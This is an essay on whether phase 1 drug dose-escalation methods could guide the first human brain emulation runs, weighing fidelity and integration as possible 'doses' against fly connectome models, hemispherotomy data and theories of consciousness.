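# Applying phase 1 dose escalation to the first human brain emulation runs

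## What a phase 1 trial does and what a first emulation run would be

A phase 1 trial is the stage at which people first take a new drug. The investigators start with a dose so small that they expect almost no effect, watch a few people for a set period, and give a larger dose to the next few only if nobody has been seriously harmed. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody is close. Whoever first runs a human emulation, if anyone ever does, will be in much the same position as a doctor giving people a new drug for the first time. Animal work and theory will suggest what to expect, but there will be no human experience to check those expectations against.

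Starting with a small dose and raising it in steps may not carry over to emulation runs. A drug's dose is measured in milligrams, but an emulation has several properties that could be raised, and there is no settled view about which of them affect safety. The emulation may also be a person, which would make it both the drug and the participant. Any recommendation about human runs depends on a technology that does not exist yet.

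### The parts of a phase 1 trial

The main purpose of phase 1 is to find which doses people can take safely. Investigators also measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug and look for early signs of benefit, but testing whether the drug works is mostly left to later, much larger trials.

Suppose a company has a new cancer tablet. Its protocol, the document that an ethics committee must approve before anyone takes the drug, lists four doses. The lowest, the starting dose, is based on animal studies, with a safety margin. Three patients take it, and they make up the first cohort, the group of subjects who get the same dose at the same stage. The investigators then monitor them for 28 days, the observation window, and count dose-limiting toxicities, which are harms that the protocol names in advance as serious enough to weigh against raising the dose. Severe liver damage would be one,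 but an afternoon of nausea would not. The company has also set a limit, so it will carry a dose forward only if fewer than one patient in three has a dose-limiting toxicity at that dose.

| Dose | Patients | Patients with a dose-limiting toxicity | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg (starting dose) | 3 | 0 | Go up |
| 20 mg | 3 | 0 | Go up |
| 40 mg | 3, then 3 more | 1 of 6 | Go up |
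| 60 mg | 3 | 2 of 3 | Stop |

The maximum tolerated dose here is 40 mg, the highest dose at which the rate of dose-limiting toxicity stayed within the limit. Adding three patients at 40 mg follows one of several common escalation rules. Two features of the scheme will matter for emulations. It detects only harms that appear within the window, and it makes sense only if a higher dose is never safer than a lower one, an assumption called monotone harm.

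The example is a cancer trial, and most first trials of other drugs look different. For a blood-pressure tablet, the subjects are usually healthy volunteers. They receive payment but no medical benefit, so sponsors and ethics committees accept very little risk to them. Some take a placebo for comparison, and researchers often stop raising the dose because the drug has reached the blood level the company wants, well before anyone is ill. Cancer trials were developed around drugs that kill all kinds of dividing cells, and giving those to healthy people would be indefensible. The subjects are therefore patients, typically people for whom standard treatment has stopped working. They might benefit, and the protocol allows for a fair minority having a serious reaction at the top dose. The concept of a maximum tolerated dose comes mainly from cancer trials.

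A first human emulation looks more like a healthy volunteer than a patient, since the test doesn't benefit it. But a dying donor who saw the emulation as a way to survive could argue for the terms offered to patients, who accept more risk for a chance of benefit. Neither kind of trial was designed for such a case, and the choice between them changes how much harm a protocol may allow before the run has to stop.

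### From a scan to a run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a book-length survey of the field, divides the path to an emulation into three stages. In the first, researchers record the neurons of a living animal as they fire, using implanted electrodes or fluorescent indicators viewed under a microscope. Where they can, they also switch particular neurons on or off to see what follows. In the second, after the animal has died, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The scan is all the data taken from the donor's brain. Collecting it with these methods destroys the brain, so a donor would never meet the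 emulation.

In the third stage, modellers give each neuron an equation. In the simplest kind, called integrate-and-fire, the neuron adds up incoming signals until they reach a threshold, fires, and returns to its resting value. More detailed kinds track the separate ion channels in the cell's membrane. A connectome gives the wiring but not the strength of each connection or how readily a given cell fires, so modellers have to fit those numbers to recordings or guess them. The computer then repeatedly updates every neuron, passes on the signals and advances the simulated time by a small step. A run is one period of this simulation.

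Following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation need only match its target's outputs, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there is none. The web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), also sets minimum requirements. An emulation must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, model different cell types, treat each neuron as at least a single point with its own dynamics, and run on the time scale of individual spikes. A model can meet these requirements and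 still have low fidelity, which is the degree to which it matches the donor's brain in structure, dynamics and behaviour.

Because an emulation is software, its operators can do things to it that no doctor can do to a patient. They can pause it, which also stops its subjective time, the simulated seconds counted inside the run. They can save its state as a snapshot, then resume from it, reset the emulation to an earlier moment, or start a second run alongside the first as a copy. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on whole brain emulation, points out that the biological brain has no back-ups, whereas an engineered replacement could save its state. Operators can also change the speed factor, which is the number of subjective seconds that pass per second on the wall clock. At a factor of 0.01, the 28-day window of the cancer trial would contain less than seven hours of subjective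 time. At 100, it would contain more than seven and a half years.

Emulation would give a trial designer more control than a drug trial does. Experimenters can end a run themselves, whereas a drug stays in the blood until the body clears it. Two copies from one snapshot also differ only in what the experimenters then do to them, which has never been true of two subjects in a drug trial. But an emulation that suffered for an hour before a reset still suffered for that hour, even if it doesn't remember it afterward, and copying a run that goes badly adds to the number of bad runs. How to count such copies is contested. *Replication Ethics* (2017) bases its argument on the assumption that emulations are conscious and keep the original's identity even when several exist at once. Anyone who instead considers each copy a new person will count the harms differently.

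### Where emulation stands

The best-known whole-brain model of an animal with complex behaviour is of the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) used the connectome of an adult fly's central brain to simulate 127,400 neurons, all following the same simple integrate-and-fire rule. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited the neurons it connected to. The model had only one free parameter. When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, one of the neurons that fired in response was MN9, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ. The same thing happens when a real fly tastes sugar.

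The strongest evidence for the model comes from two checks. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar input reached MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 with the true wiring. They also activated 106 cell types one at a time, first in the model and then, using light, in living flies. In the model, 11 of these activated MN9, and 10 of the 11 moved the proboscis in living flies. Of the 95 that did not activate MN9 in the model, 4 moved the proboscis anyway. These results are impressive for such a crude model, but they cover only feeding and, in further tests, antennal grooming. Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, and the model leaves out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that retunes whole circuits. Shiu and colleagues expect the absolute firing rates to be wrong. Leaving out neuromodulation would be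 a serious problem in a human emulation, because mood, arousal and fear depend heavily on it, and those are among the first things anyone looking for harm would want to measure.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom and then eating. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined the 2024 brain model to published models of the fly's visual system and body. Every 15 milliseconds the program feeds sensory signals to the brain model and reads a handful of the fly's over one thousand descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. Their activity steers controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand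 how strongly each neuron steers, and it describes the visual input as somewhat "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

The main objection came within weeks. Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system, about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly body, trained a small network to link the two, and got a fly that walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suspects that any random network connected to the body this way might do the same, and notes that Eon has not published enough detail for others to tell. Shiu partly agreed, saying that Eon's result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The objection concerns the link between brain and body, and does not undermine the 2024 study, in which random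 rewiring did break the behaviour. Eon has not reported the same control for the embodied fly. In the autumn of 2026, a review in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, *Муха на экране* ("The Fly on the Screen"), found that the company still had no peer-reviewed paper on connecting the brain model to the body. The review also traces the 91 percent accuracy quoted in coverage of Eon's fly to the 2024 study, where it is the share of 164 testable predictions that held up, all of them about feeding and grooming.

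*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett et al., 2026), published in September 2026, maps the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord. The map covers some 166,700 neurons, and according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Within days programmers were using the data to play video games. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, describes one engineer who fed frames of Doom into the simulated fly's sensory neurons and, whenever the player took damage, sent a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells as a punishment signal. Some onlookers asked whether this was torture. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody has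 uploaded a fly, that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The one that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had overtrained on a single track and hardly used its visual input. Mineault is persuasive on the engineering, but he mostly asserts his claim about consciousness rather than arguing for it. For anyone planning human runs, it is worrying that hobbyists could use a newly released connectome so easily, without any review.

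Emulating a human brain is a much harder problem. The short summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No laboratory has recorded a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any organism. According to the web edition, the nearest attempts covered about half the neurons in the worm and about 80 percent of the brain in a larval zebrafish. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Images of an entire human brain would fill more than a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), and running the model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and around 10 exaflops (10 billion billion operations a second).

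The summary sets the budget for a human connectome at $100 billion, or a little over $1 for each of about 86 billion neurons. Recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 a neuron, which would come to $8.6 trillion at human scale, so the budget depends on a steep further fall in price. The team projects a cost near $1 a neuron by 2030. Simulations of nearly human size have already run on large clusters, but they used much-simplified neurons and had no synapse-level map of a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". Eon is more hopeful about the next step. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years, with the human brain as its long-term goal.

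*Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the Carboncopies Foundation's December newsletter, argues that turning data into models and showing that the models are right has become harder than collecting the data. It adds that there is "currently no validated working model of any brain", even for animals with a few hundred neurons. Whichever problem is harder, the lack of a validated model matters most for phase 1 design. Drugs reach people after animal studies whose results can be interpreted, but no one has yet shown that an animal stage works for emulation.

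### Why an emulation might be a research subject

A brain emulation, unlike a weather model, might have welfare, because it copies the dynamics that presumably gave rise to welfare in the original. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Anders Sandberg (2014) proposed handling this uncertainty by assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the system it copies, and treating it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then get the care that laboratory rules require for a mouse. By the same reasoning, a human emulation would get the protections of a human research subject, including consent, independent review and the right to withdraw.

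This rule is for acting without knowing whether emulations are conscious. Sandberg claims only that mistreating a being that can suffer is a worse error than being considerate to a program that cannot. If the program feels nothing, the safeguards slow medical research for no one's benefit. That delay seems small next to the risk of mistreatment for the first few human runs, when the work is expensive and slow anyway. It would be harder to accept later, with thousands of runs a day.

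The opposing view is that no computation is conscious, however closely it follows a brain. John Searle held that a computer simulating a brain no more understands or feels than a computer simulating a storm gets wet. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure and leads to a similar conclusion about conventional computers, because their chips lack the brain's causal organisation even if the software copies the brain. If Searle or the theory is right, emulations presumably have no ethical weight, as *Replication Ethics* grants, and a dose-escalation protocol would protect nobody except perhaps the donor's family and the public.

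Neither the contrary view nor its denial is generally accepted. An ethics committee can ask for precautions without deciding between them, just as it can ask for a low starting dose without knowing that a drug is toxic. Carboncopies also worries about the opposite failure, in which a restorative emulation behaves exactly like the patient but has no experiences. Such a run could not cause suffering, but it would fail a patient who hoped to survive.

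### What exists on paper for human runs

No organisation appears to have published a protocol for running a human emulation. The most likely place for one is Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework*, whose public overview covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. Under safety and oversight, the foundation promises principles for safety review, transparency and accountability, and it wants oversight in place before it is needed. The overview contains no starting level, list of harms or condition for ending a run. Carboncopies calls the framework a living document and still described it as work in progress at the end of 2025. The foundation's ethics site, *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation*, offers readings, a panel discussion and a form for registering concerns.

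Other documents cover only part of the subject. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) discusses whom to upload first and compares the choice to selecting the first astronauts. It favors a candidate who knows AI research well and understands the dangers of a runaway intelligence, because it is mainly concerned with the risk the emulation poses to humanity. It says little about the risk to the emulation. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads. The framework could one day supply a scale for measuring fidelity, but from Eon's description it would not establish how much fidelity is safe to begin with. A proposal by the entrepreneur and lawyer Martine Rothblatt to awaken digital minds in small steps comes closest to the idea of increasing something gradually for the sake of the mind concerned.

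## How much of the brain is run: fidelity and integration as the dose

Dose escalation requires a quantity that investigators can raise in small steps. Milligrams suit drug trials because they have four properties that escalation relies on. A pharmacist can measure the dose before a patient takes it. Any two doses can be ranked by size. Investigators can make the dose small enough to have no effect. And for most drugs, a higher dose is at least as harmful as a lower one, so if 40 mg does not harm patients, that is evidence that 20 mg is also safe.

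The literature on emulation does not seem to list these as conditions, but a dose variable for emulations would need all four, for the same reasons. If nobody can measure it, two runs at the same nominal level may differ in their actual dose. If its levels have no order, nobody can tell which of two levels is higher. If it has no harmless setting, the first emulation takes the full risk. And if harm does not rise with it, a good result at one level is no evidence that lower levels are safe, and the usual rules for escalation have no basis.

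Fidelity and integration seem to be the properties of an emulation most like an amount of brain. Integration is how much of the brain runs together as one connected system. Both seem as if they could start near zero and increase until the whole brain is emulated.

### Levels of detail

Most discussions of fidelity start from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which ranks models on eleven levels by how fine their parts are. The ranking adapts one that John Fiala proposed at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

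| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole areas as modules, connected according to a map for the species |
| 3. Analog network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual firing and changing synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages across the membrane |
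| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where they lie inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

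The 2024 fly model, with its integrate-and-fire neurons, is at about level 4. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected a human emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9.

How much detail an emulation needs depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom, because the light and the atoms change on very different scales. They cannot do the same for a turbulent fluid, where small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain has scale separation at some level, a model at that level can leave out everything finer. If it has none at any level, whole brain emulation is not feasible.

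Level of detail is easy to measure as a dose because the designers choose it, and its levels have a clear order. But that order reflects detail and the computing required, which may have little to do with what the emulation is like. If the cut-off lies at level 5, moving from 5 to 6 would take much more computing and change nothing, while moving from 4 to 5 might turn a model that hardly works into a person. A level 4 model is also a different model from a level 5 one, with its own errors, whereas 20 mg of a drug is a smaller amount of the same drug as 40 mg.

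The roadmap has another scale for grading results. Its lowest levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that joins the two, none of which runs. Criterion 3 requires a range of the basic activity that brains of the species produce, such as slow-wave sleep and wakefulness. Criterion 4 requires the full range of human behaviour and learning, and criterion 5 requires activity closer to the donor's than to any other brain's. Criterion 6 has three parts: the emulation can fill a social role such as a job (6a), it has experiences of the same kind as the donor's brain would have had (6b), and it is a continuation of the donor (6c). Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set these parts aside and note that it isn't obvious whether meeting criteria 4 and 5 would also satisfy them.

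These criteria measure engineering success, not harm. An emulation in constant terror that the donor never felt would fail 6b because its experience would be of the wrong kind, and an emulation that felt nothing would fail it too. An ethics committee would consider the first outcome a disaster and far worse than the second, which would have no victim.

### Why fidelity has no single scale

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, later said that the people involved did not regard its report as a true roadmap (*Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He objected that the report dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and left out system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown system from how it behaves. Koene considers that task fundamental to any question about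 levels of detail, and until someone has done it, any choice of level is a guess.

Koene has since proposed measuring fidelity by testing behaviour. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) defines it as how well the emulation's behaviour corresponds with the donor's. To test the network, experimenters would compare how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes are distributed, how strongly neurons fire together, and how complex the response to outside stimulation is. To test the person, they would ask the emulation to find its way through mazes, match abstract figures from memory after a delay, name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, retell a story, and recall events that only the donor would know. The emulation should match the donor's profile rather than score highly, so if the donor had dyslexia, the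 emulation should have it too.

Linssen and Koene do not expect these tests to combine into a single number. Nobody has agreed on a standard set, and it isn't clear which tests are necessary, which overlap, or what score would be good enough. The design choices behind the results also interact. A modeller can divide each neuron into more compartments, store each variable with more bits, or use smaller time steps, and nobody knows in advance which would add the most fidelity for the same computing power. Uploading may itself change someone's personality and goals, so Linssen and Koene suggest running the tests soon after the upload, before such changes confuse the comparison. They consider a comprehensive set of tests necessary for judging fidelity but not sufficient.

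Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar position by considering how to build emulations. They grade each feature in their minimum requirements, as well as plasticity and neuromodulation, on its own scale, and they name the lack of standard evaluation criteria as one of the field's main obstacles. Suppose one human emulation has an accurate connectome but no neuromodulation, while another has many interacting neuromodulators but a connectome filled in from statistical rules. The first ranks higher on connectivity and the second on neuromodulation. No fact about the two models settles which is the higher dose level, so a committee could not say whether moving from one to the other was an escalation.

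A designer could get round this by holding everything else constant and raising one component, for example from no neuromodulators to dopamine alone and then to several interacting systems. That gives an order, but most of Linssen and Koene's tests need a running emulation, and the cognitive ones need one that can follow instructions. Investigators would therefore learn the dose only after giving it, whereas in a drug trial they know it beforehand.

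### Why partial fidelity might be the worst state

It is harder to say whether lower fidelity is safer. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, a fictional emulation built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, with many of her parameters set to averages across them. At first her processing has little coherence. Bradley and Saad think it would be a stretch to credit her with beliefs or desires at this stage, and they leave open whether she can be conscious, though her likeness to a human brain suggests that she can. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, during which engineers adjust her by trial and error, her cognition resembles that of someone dreaming or in psychosis. She plausibly has sensations, emotions and thoughts, in a fragmented stream. Her thinking becomes consistent and coherent after another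 million years or so of processing.

Bradley and Saad use the story to argue that making an emulation's goals safe for humanity would probably mean mistreating it. The stages also suggest an argument that Emma's middle stage is her worst, though Bradley and Saad don't claim this. An emulation can suffer only if it can have experiences, and that is least likely at the lowest fidelity. At perfect fidelity, it would feel what the donor would have felt in the same situation. In between, it may be able to have experiences but be impaired in ways that make suffering likely. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has expressed this fear about impaired artificial minds in general. Emma also takes longer to become coherent than most people would guess, because each adjustment has to be tested with another run.

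A crude formula shows what this argument depends on. Pretend that fidelity is one number, *f*, running from 0 to 1, and that the capacity for experience grows in proportion to it. For each unit of that capacity, let the harm from malfunction be 1 − *f*, so that it disappears when the copy is perfect. Let *c* be the harm that comes from the emulation's circumstances, such as knowing that it is a copy and that its operators can delete it. Then

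harm = *f* × (1 − *f* + *c*)

and harm is greatest at *f* = (1 + *c*) / 2. If *c* is 0.2, the peak is at a fidelity of 0.6, where harm is 0.36, compared with 0.2 for a perfect emulation. If *c* is 1 or more, harm rises all the way to the top, as it does for most drugs. The shape of the curve therefore turns on whether a working emulation's circumstances are worse for it than the defects of a half-working one. The shape also changes if the capacity for experience doesn't grow smoothly but switches on at some threshold. Harm is then greatest just above the threshold and falls from there, so a protocol that went up in small steps would pass from complete safety straight into the worst state.

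There is also a good case that a badly made emulation is at less risk of harm than a faithful one. Pain and fear depend on particular circuits working in particular ways, and most errors in an emulation would break those circuits along with everything else. When Shiu's team shuffled the connection strengths in the fly model, the feeding response almost disappeared. Severe damage to human brains often reduces awareness, as in coma. A badly made emulation may therefore be silent or in something like deep sleep, and the fragmented states in between may be no worse than ordinary dreams. Most of the wrongs that Bradley and Saad describe also need a coherent victim. In their example, OpenMind erases Emma's memories, tricks her into believing that she has escaped, and subjects her to betrayal and bereavement to test her values. She could not be deceived without beliefs or bereaved without attachments.

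This is convincing for badly broken emulations, but less so for nearly accurate ones. An emulation with accurate wiring but no neuromodulation, roughly what current methods would produce, might have working fear circuits but lack the chemical signals that normally calm them. Linssen and Koene describe some smaller faults of this sort. Missed synapses in the reconstruction could erase or distort memories, as amnesia does. Too large a time step makes simulated neurons fire in artificial synchrony, and in a living brain excessive synchrony is a mark of epileptic seizures. They also warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including some "not found in nature". All of this is conjecture too, but it suggests that the greatest danger lies at high fidelity, just short of the goal. A protocol that treated each improvement as one more step up would spend much of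 its time there.

Emma's history probably exaggerates the problem in one respect. She begins as an average of thousands of people, and averaging working brains doesn't necessarily produce one that works. An emulation made from one donor's scan would start much closer to a functioning brain. It might skip her early stages altogether, and it might begin in the middle one.

Dose escalation assumes that harm rises with the dose. The points above make that assumption unsafe for fidelity, though they don't show that harm peaks at partial fidelity. Fidelity is better treated like the purity of a drug. Manufacturers set a specification and test each batch against it, rather than giving the first volunteers an impure version and working up to the pure one. For human emulations, that would mean fixing fidelity before the first run, as high as the scan and earlier animal work allow, and escalating something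 else. The comparison is imperfect because a chemist can test a tablet without giving it to anyone, whereas evidence that the fidelity specification is good enough would have to come from emulated animals or from small pieces of human brain run on their own.

### Rothblatt's proposal to join a mind in parts

Integration is easier to measure than fidelity, because operators can count the neurons, regions and connections they have switched on before a run starts. They can also put levels in order, provided that each level contains everything in the one before it. Counting neurons alone would be a mistake, because the cerebellum holds about four-fifths of all human neurons, yet people born without one are clearly conscious. By neuron count, a run of the cerebellum alone would be 80 percent of a brain, and a run of the whole cerebral cortex would be about 20 percent.

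Rothblatt's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2011, uses integration as the dose. A digital mind cannot consent to being created, but Rothblatt argues that an ethics committee can consent for it, as parents do for a newborn, if the committee puts the mind's interests ahead of the experiment's success. To avoid harming the mind, developers would build it in stages. They would begin with a module for reasoning, including moral reasoning, and run simulations until it reasoned as well as the human original. The next module, for feelings and emotions, would end in a "black box". Instruments would confirm that the feelings were real, but nobody would be feeling them. A third module would hold the original person's memories and habits of thought.

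The developers would only then build what she calls a consciousness bridge, which connects the three modules, and they would need approval from research authorities before activating it. Rothblatt suggests that the first request should cover a small part of each module for a brief time. If the results were good, the next request would cover more, and so on until the committee trusted the protocol enough to allow permanent consciousness. She compares this with drug trials, in which a healthy volunteer first takes a very small dose for a very short time. At each step, the committee would check whether the previous trial had caused pain or fear. If the instruments showed a serious problem, the operators would put the mind to sleep at once. She accepts that some minds may still be tortured by accident, just as some drugs turn out to be dangerous after approval.

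She also offers a shorter route, in which the original's consent is enough because she considers a mindclone, her word for a digital version of a living person, to be the same person as the original. She predicts that the first mindclones will appear with little formal protection, because regulators will see them as "just code" until the mindclones have persuaded the public otherwise.

Her mindclones are not emulations, because software would build them from a person's digital records (mindfiles) without scanning a brain. Linssen and Koene class her approach as a statistical model, which puts it in the same category as Zanichelli's example of a language model trained on a diary. An engineer who designs a mind from records can put reasoning in one module and feeling in another, and keep them apart until both are finished. In a scanned brain, the same neurons take part in reasoning, feeling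 and remembering, and they are already connected. To separate these functions, the operators would have to cut connections that the donor had, which would leave the emulation with what a neurologist would call a lesion.

### Whether unconnected pain hurts anyone

The plan's safety depends on the claim that feelings in the separate module hurt nobody. Rothblatt takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that some victims of terrible abuse dissociate, as if the abuse had happened to someone else, and suggested that this may be the normal condition of beings without an integrated consciousness. She concludes that without a concept of self there is nobody to suffer. She grants that pain may still occur and can "hurt like hell", but considers it automatic rather than personal. She says most animals are in this condition.

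One clinical observation supports part of this. Some patients with brain damage report pain that they recognise as pain but do not mind, so a person can sense pain without being distressed by it. But those patients still have a concept of self. Rothblatt's second module would lack a self but contain emotions as well as sensations, so it would still have the distress. Dissociation is also weak support. People who dissociate have a self and use it to keep something unbearable at a distance, so their experience is little evidence about a system that never had a self.

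If suffering needs a concept of self, then most laboratory animals cannot suffer and neither, presumably, can newborn babies. Few people accept this. Researchers give mice painkillers, and surgeons anaesthetise infants. Sandberg's rule of treating an emulated mouse like a mouse would also lose its purpose. Some responsiveness survives without most of the brain structures that a self would seem to need. *Situational Understanding in the Human and the Machine* notes that children born without a cortex respond to objects placed in their hands, though this does not prove that they are aware.

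Rothblatt may still be right. Philosophers who hold higher-order theories, on which a state becomes conscious only when the mind represents itself as being in it, could accept something like her conclusion. But her plan places ethics approval just before the bridge, after the developers have built and tested the module for feelings. If unconnected pain does hurt, the worst harm would happen before the committee began its review, and the engineers would have confirmed with their instruments that the pain was real. A protocol that uses integration as the dose should therefore start its review when the first component capable of pain or fear starts to run.

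### What isolated human cortex does

Surgeons have already created something like a partial run in children with severe epilepsy. In a hemispherotomy, they disconnect a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, from the rest of the brain but leave it in place with its blood supply. The child wakes and recovers with the connected hemisphere. The disconnected tissue stays alive and active, but it receives almost no sensory input and cannot move anything.

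In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini define an island of awareness as a conscious stream that sensory input doesn't shape and that cannot express itself through movement. They consider whether one might exist in a disconnected hemisphere, a brain kept alive outside the skull, or a cerebral organoid, a small structure of brain tissue grown from stem cells. No one has found one, but people who temporarily lose nearly all contact with the world can stay vividly conscious. Some patients with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause complete paralysis and block much sensation, later recall intense hallucinations. Some patients given ketamine, an anaesthetic that can cut them off from their surroundings and their bodies, have "vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences". An emulated brain region without senses or a voice would be similarly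 cut off, but nobody could ask it afterwards what, if anything, it had experienced.

The best data come from *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025). The team searched the records of children referred to an epilepsy surgery centre in Milan between 2005 and 2020 and found 10 who met its criteria. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in 7 of them and a large part of one, covering the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, in the other 3. Each child had an EEG, a scalp recording of the brain's electrical activity, while awake in the year before surgery and another at least six months after it. The team removed all stretches of the recordings with epileptic discharges, then compared the isolated cortex with the matching cortex on the other side, and each side with its own recording before surgery.

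The researchers measured the strength of slow waves, between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second, and the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the signal weakens as frequency rises. Earlier work had linked a steeper fall to deeper unconsciousness during sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury. After surgery, the isolated cortex showed prominent slow waves, and its exponent fell to values typical of deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state. Compared with recordings from other children across the sleep–wake cycle, activity in the connected hemisphere resembled wakefulness and activity in the isolated one resembled deep sleep. The pattern lasted for years.

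Colombo and colleagues say that these results provisionally support absent or reduced awareness. They are right to be cautious, because the sample was only ten children and surgeons disconnected this cortex because it was diseased. People also sometimes have experiences in deep sleep and deep sedation, so slow waves do not prove unconsciousness. Brain scans are less reassuring. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two children, and a classifier matched the isolated hemisphere to patients in a minimally conscious state. A 2026 study, *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, reports continuing activity in a network that is prominent when people rest and think about themselves. But Colombo and colleagues note that networks like these also stay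 coordinated in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep, so the scans cannot show whether the isolated hemisphere is aware. The EEG evidence is stronger because it uses a measure that researchers have checked against states in which people could later report whether they had been conscious.

Animal studies suggest that the activity of an isolated piece of cortex depends on its size. Bayne and colleagues cite experiments on slabs of cortex cut off from the rest of the brain. Slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres produced only occasional bursts, at most one every ten seconds. Slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres, about the size of one fold of the human cortex, settled into slow waves at about one per second, like those of dreamless sleep. If a small emulated piece behaved the same way, the lowest levels of integration would be nearly silent, and the levels above them would resemble sleep. This is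 the best evidence that integration can be lowered to a nearly harmless level.

An isolated piece of emulated cortex can be expected to sleep only if the operators leave it alone. Isolated cortex probably sleeps because it has lost the input from the thalamus and brainstem that keeps the rest of the brain awake. Bayne and colleagues raise the possibility that replacing this input, for example by stimulating the neurons directly, could restore some form of consciousness. Modellers routinely feed a simulated patch of cortex a steady background signal in place of the missing brain, because the patch tends to fall silent without it. In a human emulation, this signal might wake a piece of cortex that would otherwise have slept. Bayne and colleagues leave open whether the arousal systems only trigger consciousness in the cortex or are part of what consciousness is made of. If they are only a trigger,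 an artificial signal could replace them, but if they are part of it, cortex run without them would stay unconscious however strongly the operators stimulated it.

### Theories that disagree about the hardware

The argument so far assumes that a simulated connection plays the same role as a real one. Functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in neurons or in software, supports this assumption. Sandberg and Bostrom note that their criterion for a conscious emulation depends on such a view. If functionalism is right, switching off simulated connections has the same effect on an emulation as cutting nerve fibres has on a patient, so the evidence from hemispherotomy carries over. Functionalism alone doesn't settle how much integration consciousness needs. According to global workspace theory, one functionalist proposal, information becomes conscious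 when it is broadcast widely across the brain, so small, separate regions would be safe.

Integrated information theory, by contrast, measures consciousness by phi, which is roughly how much the parts of a system, acting together, constrain the system's own past and future beyond what they would if the system were cut at its weakest link. Proponents argue that an ordinary computer scores very low whatever it runs, because each transistor interacts with a few others in much the same arrangement whether the computer is running a brain emulation or a spreadsheet. If they are right, no integration setting could hurt an emulation on ordinary servers.

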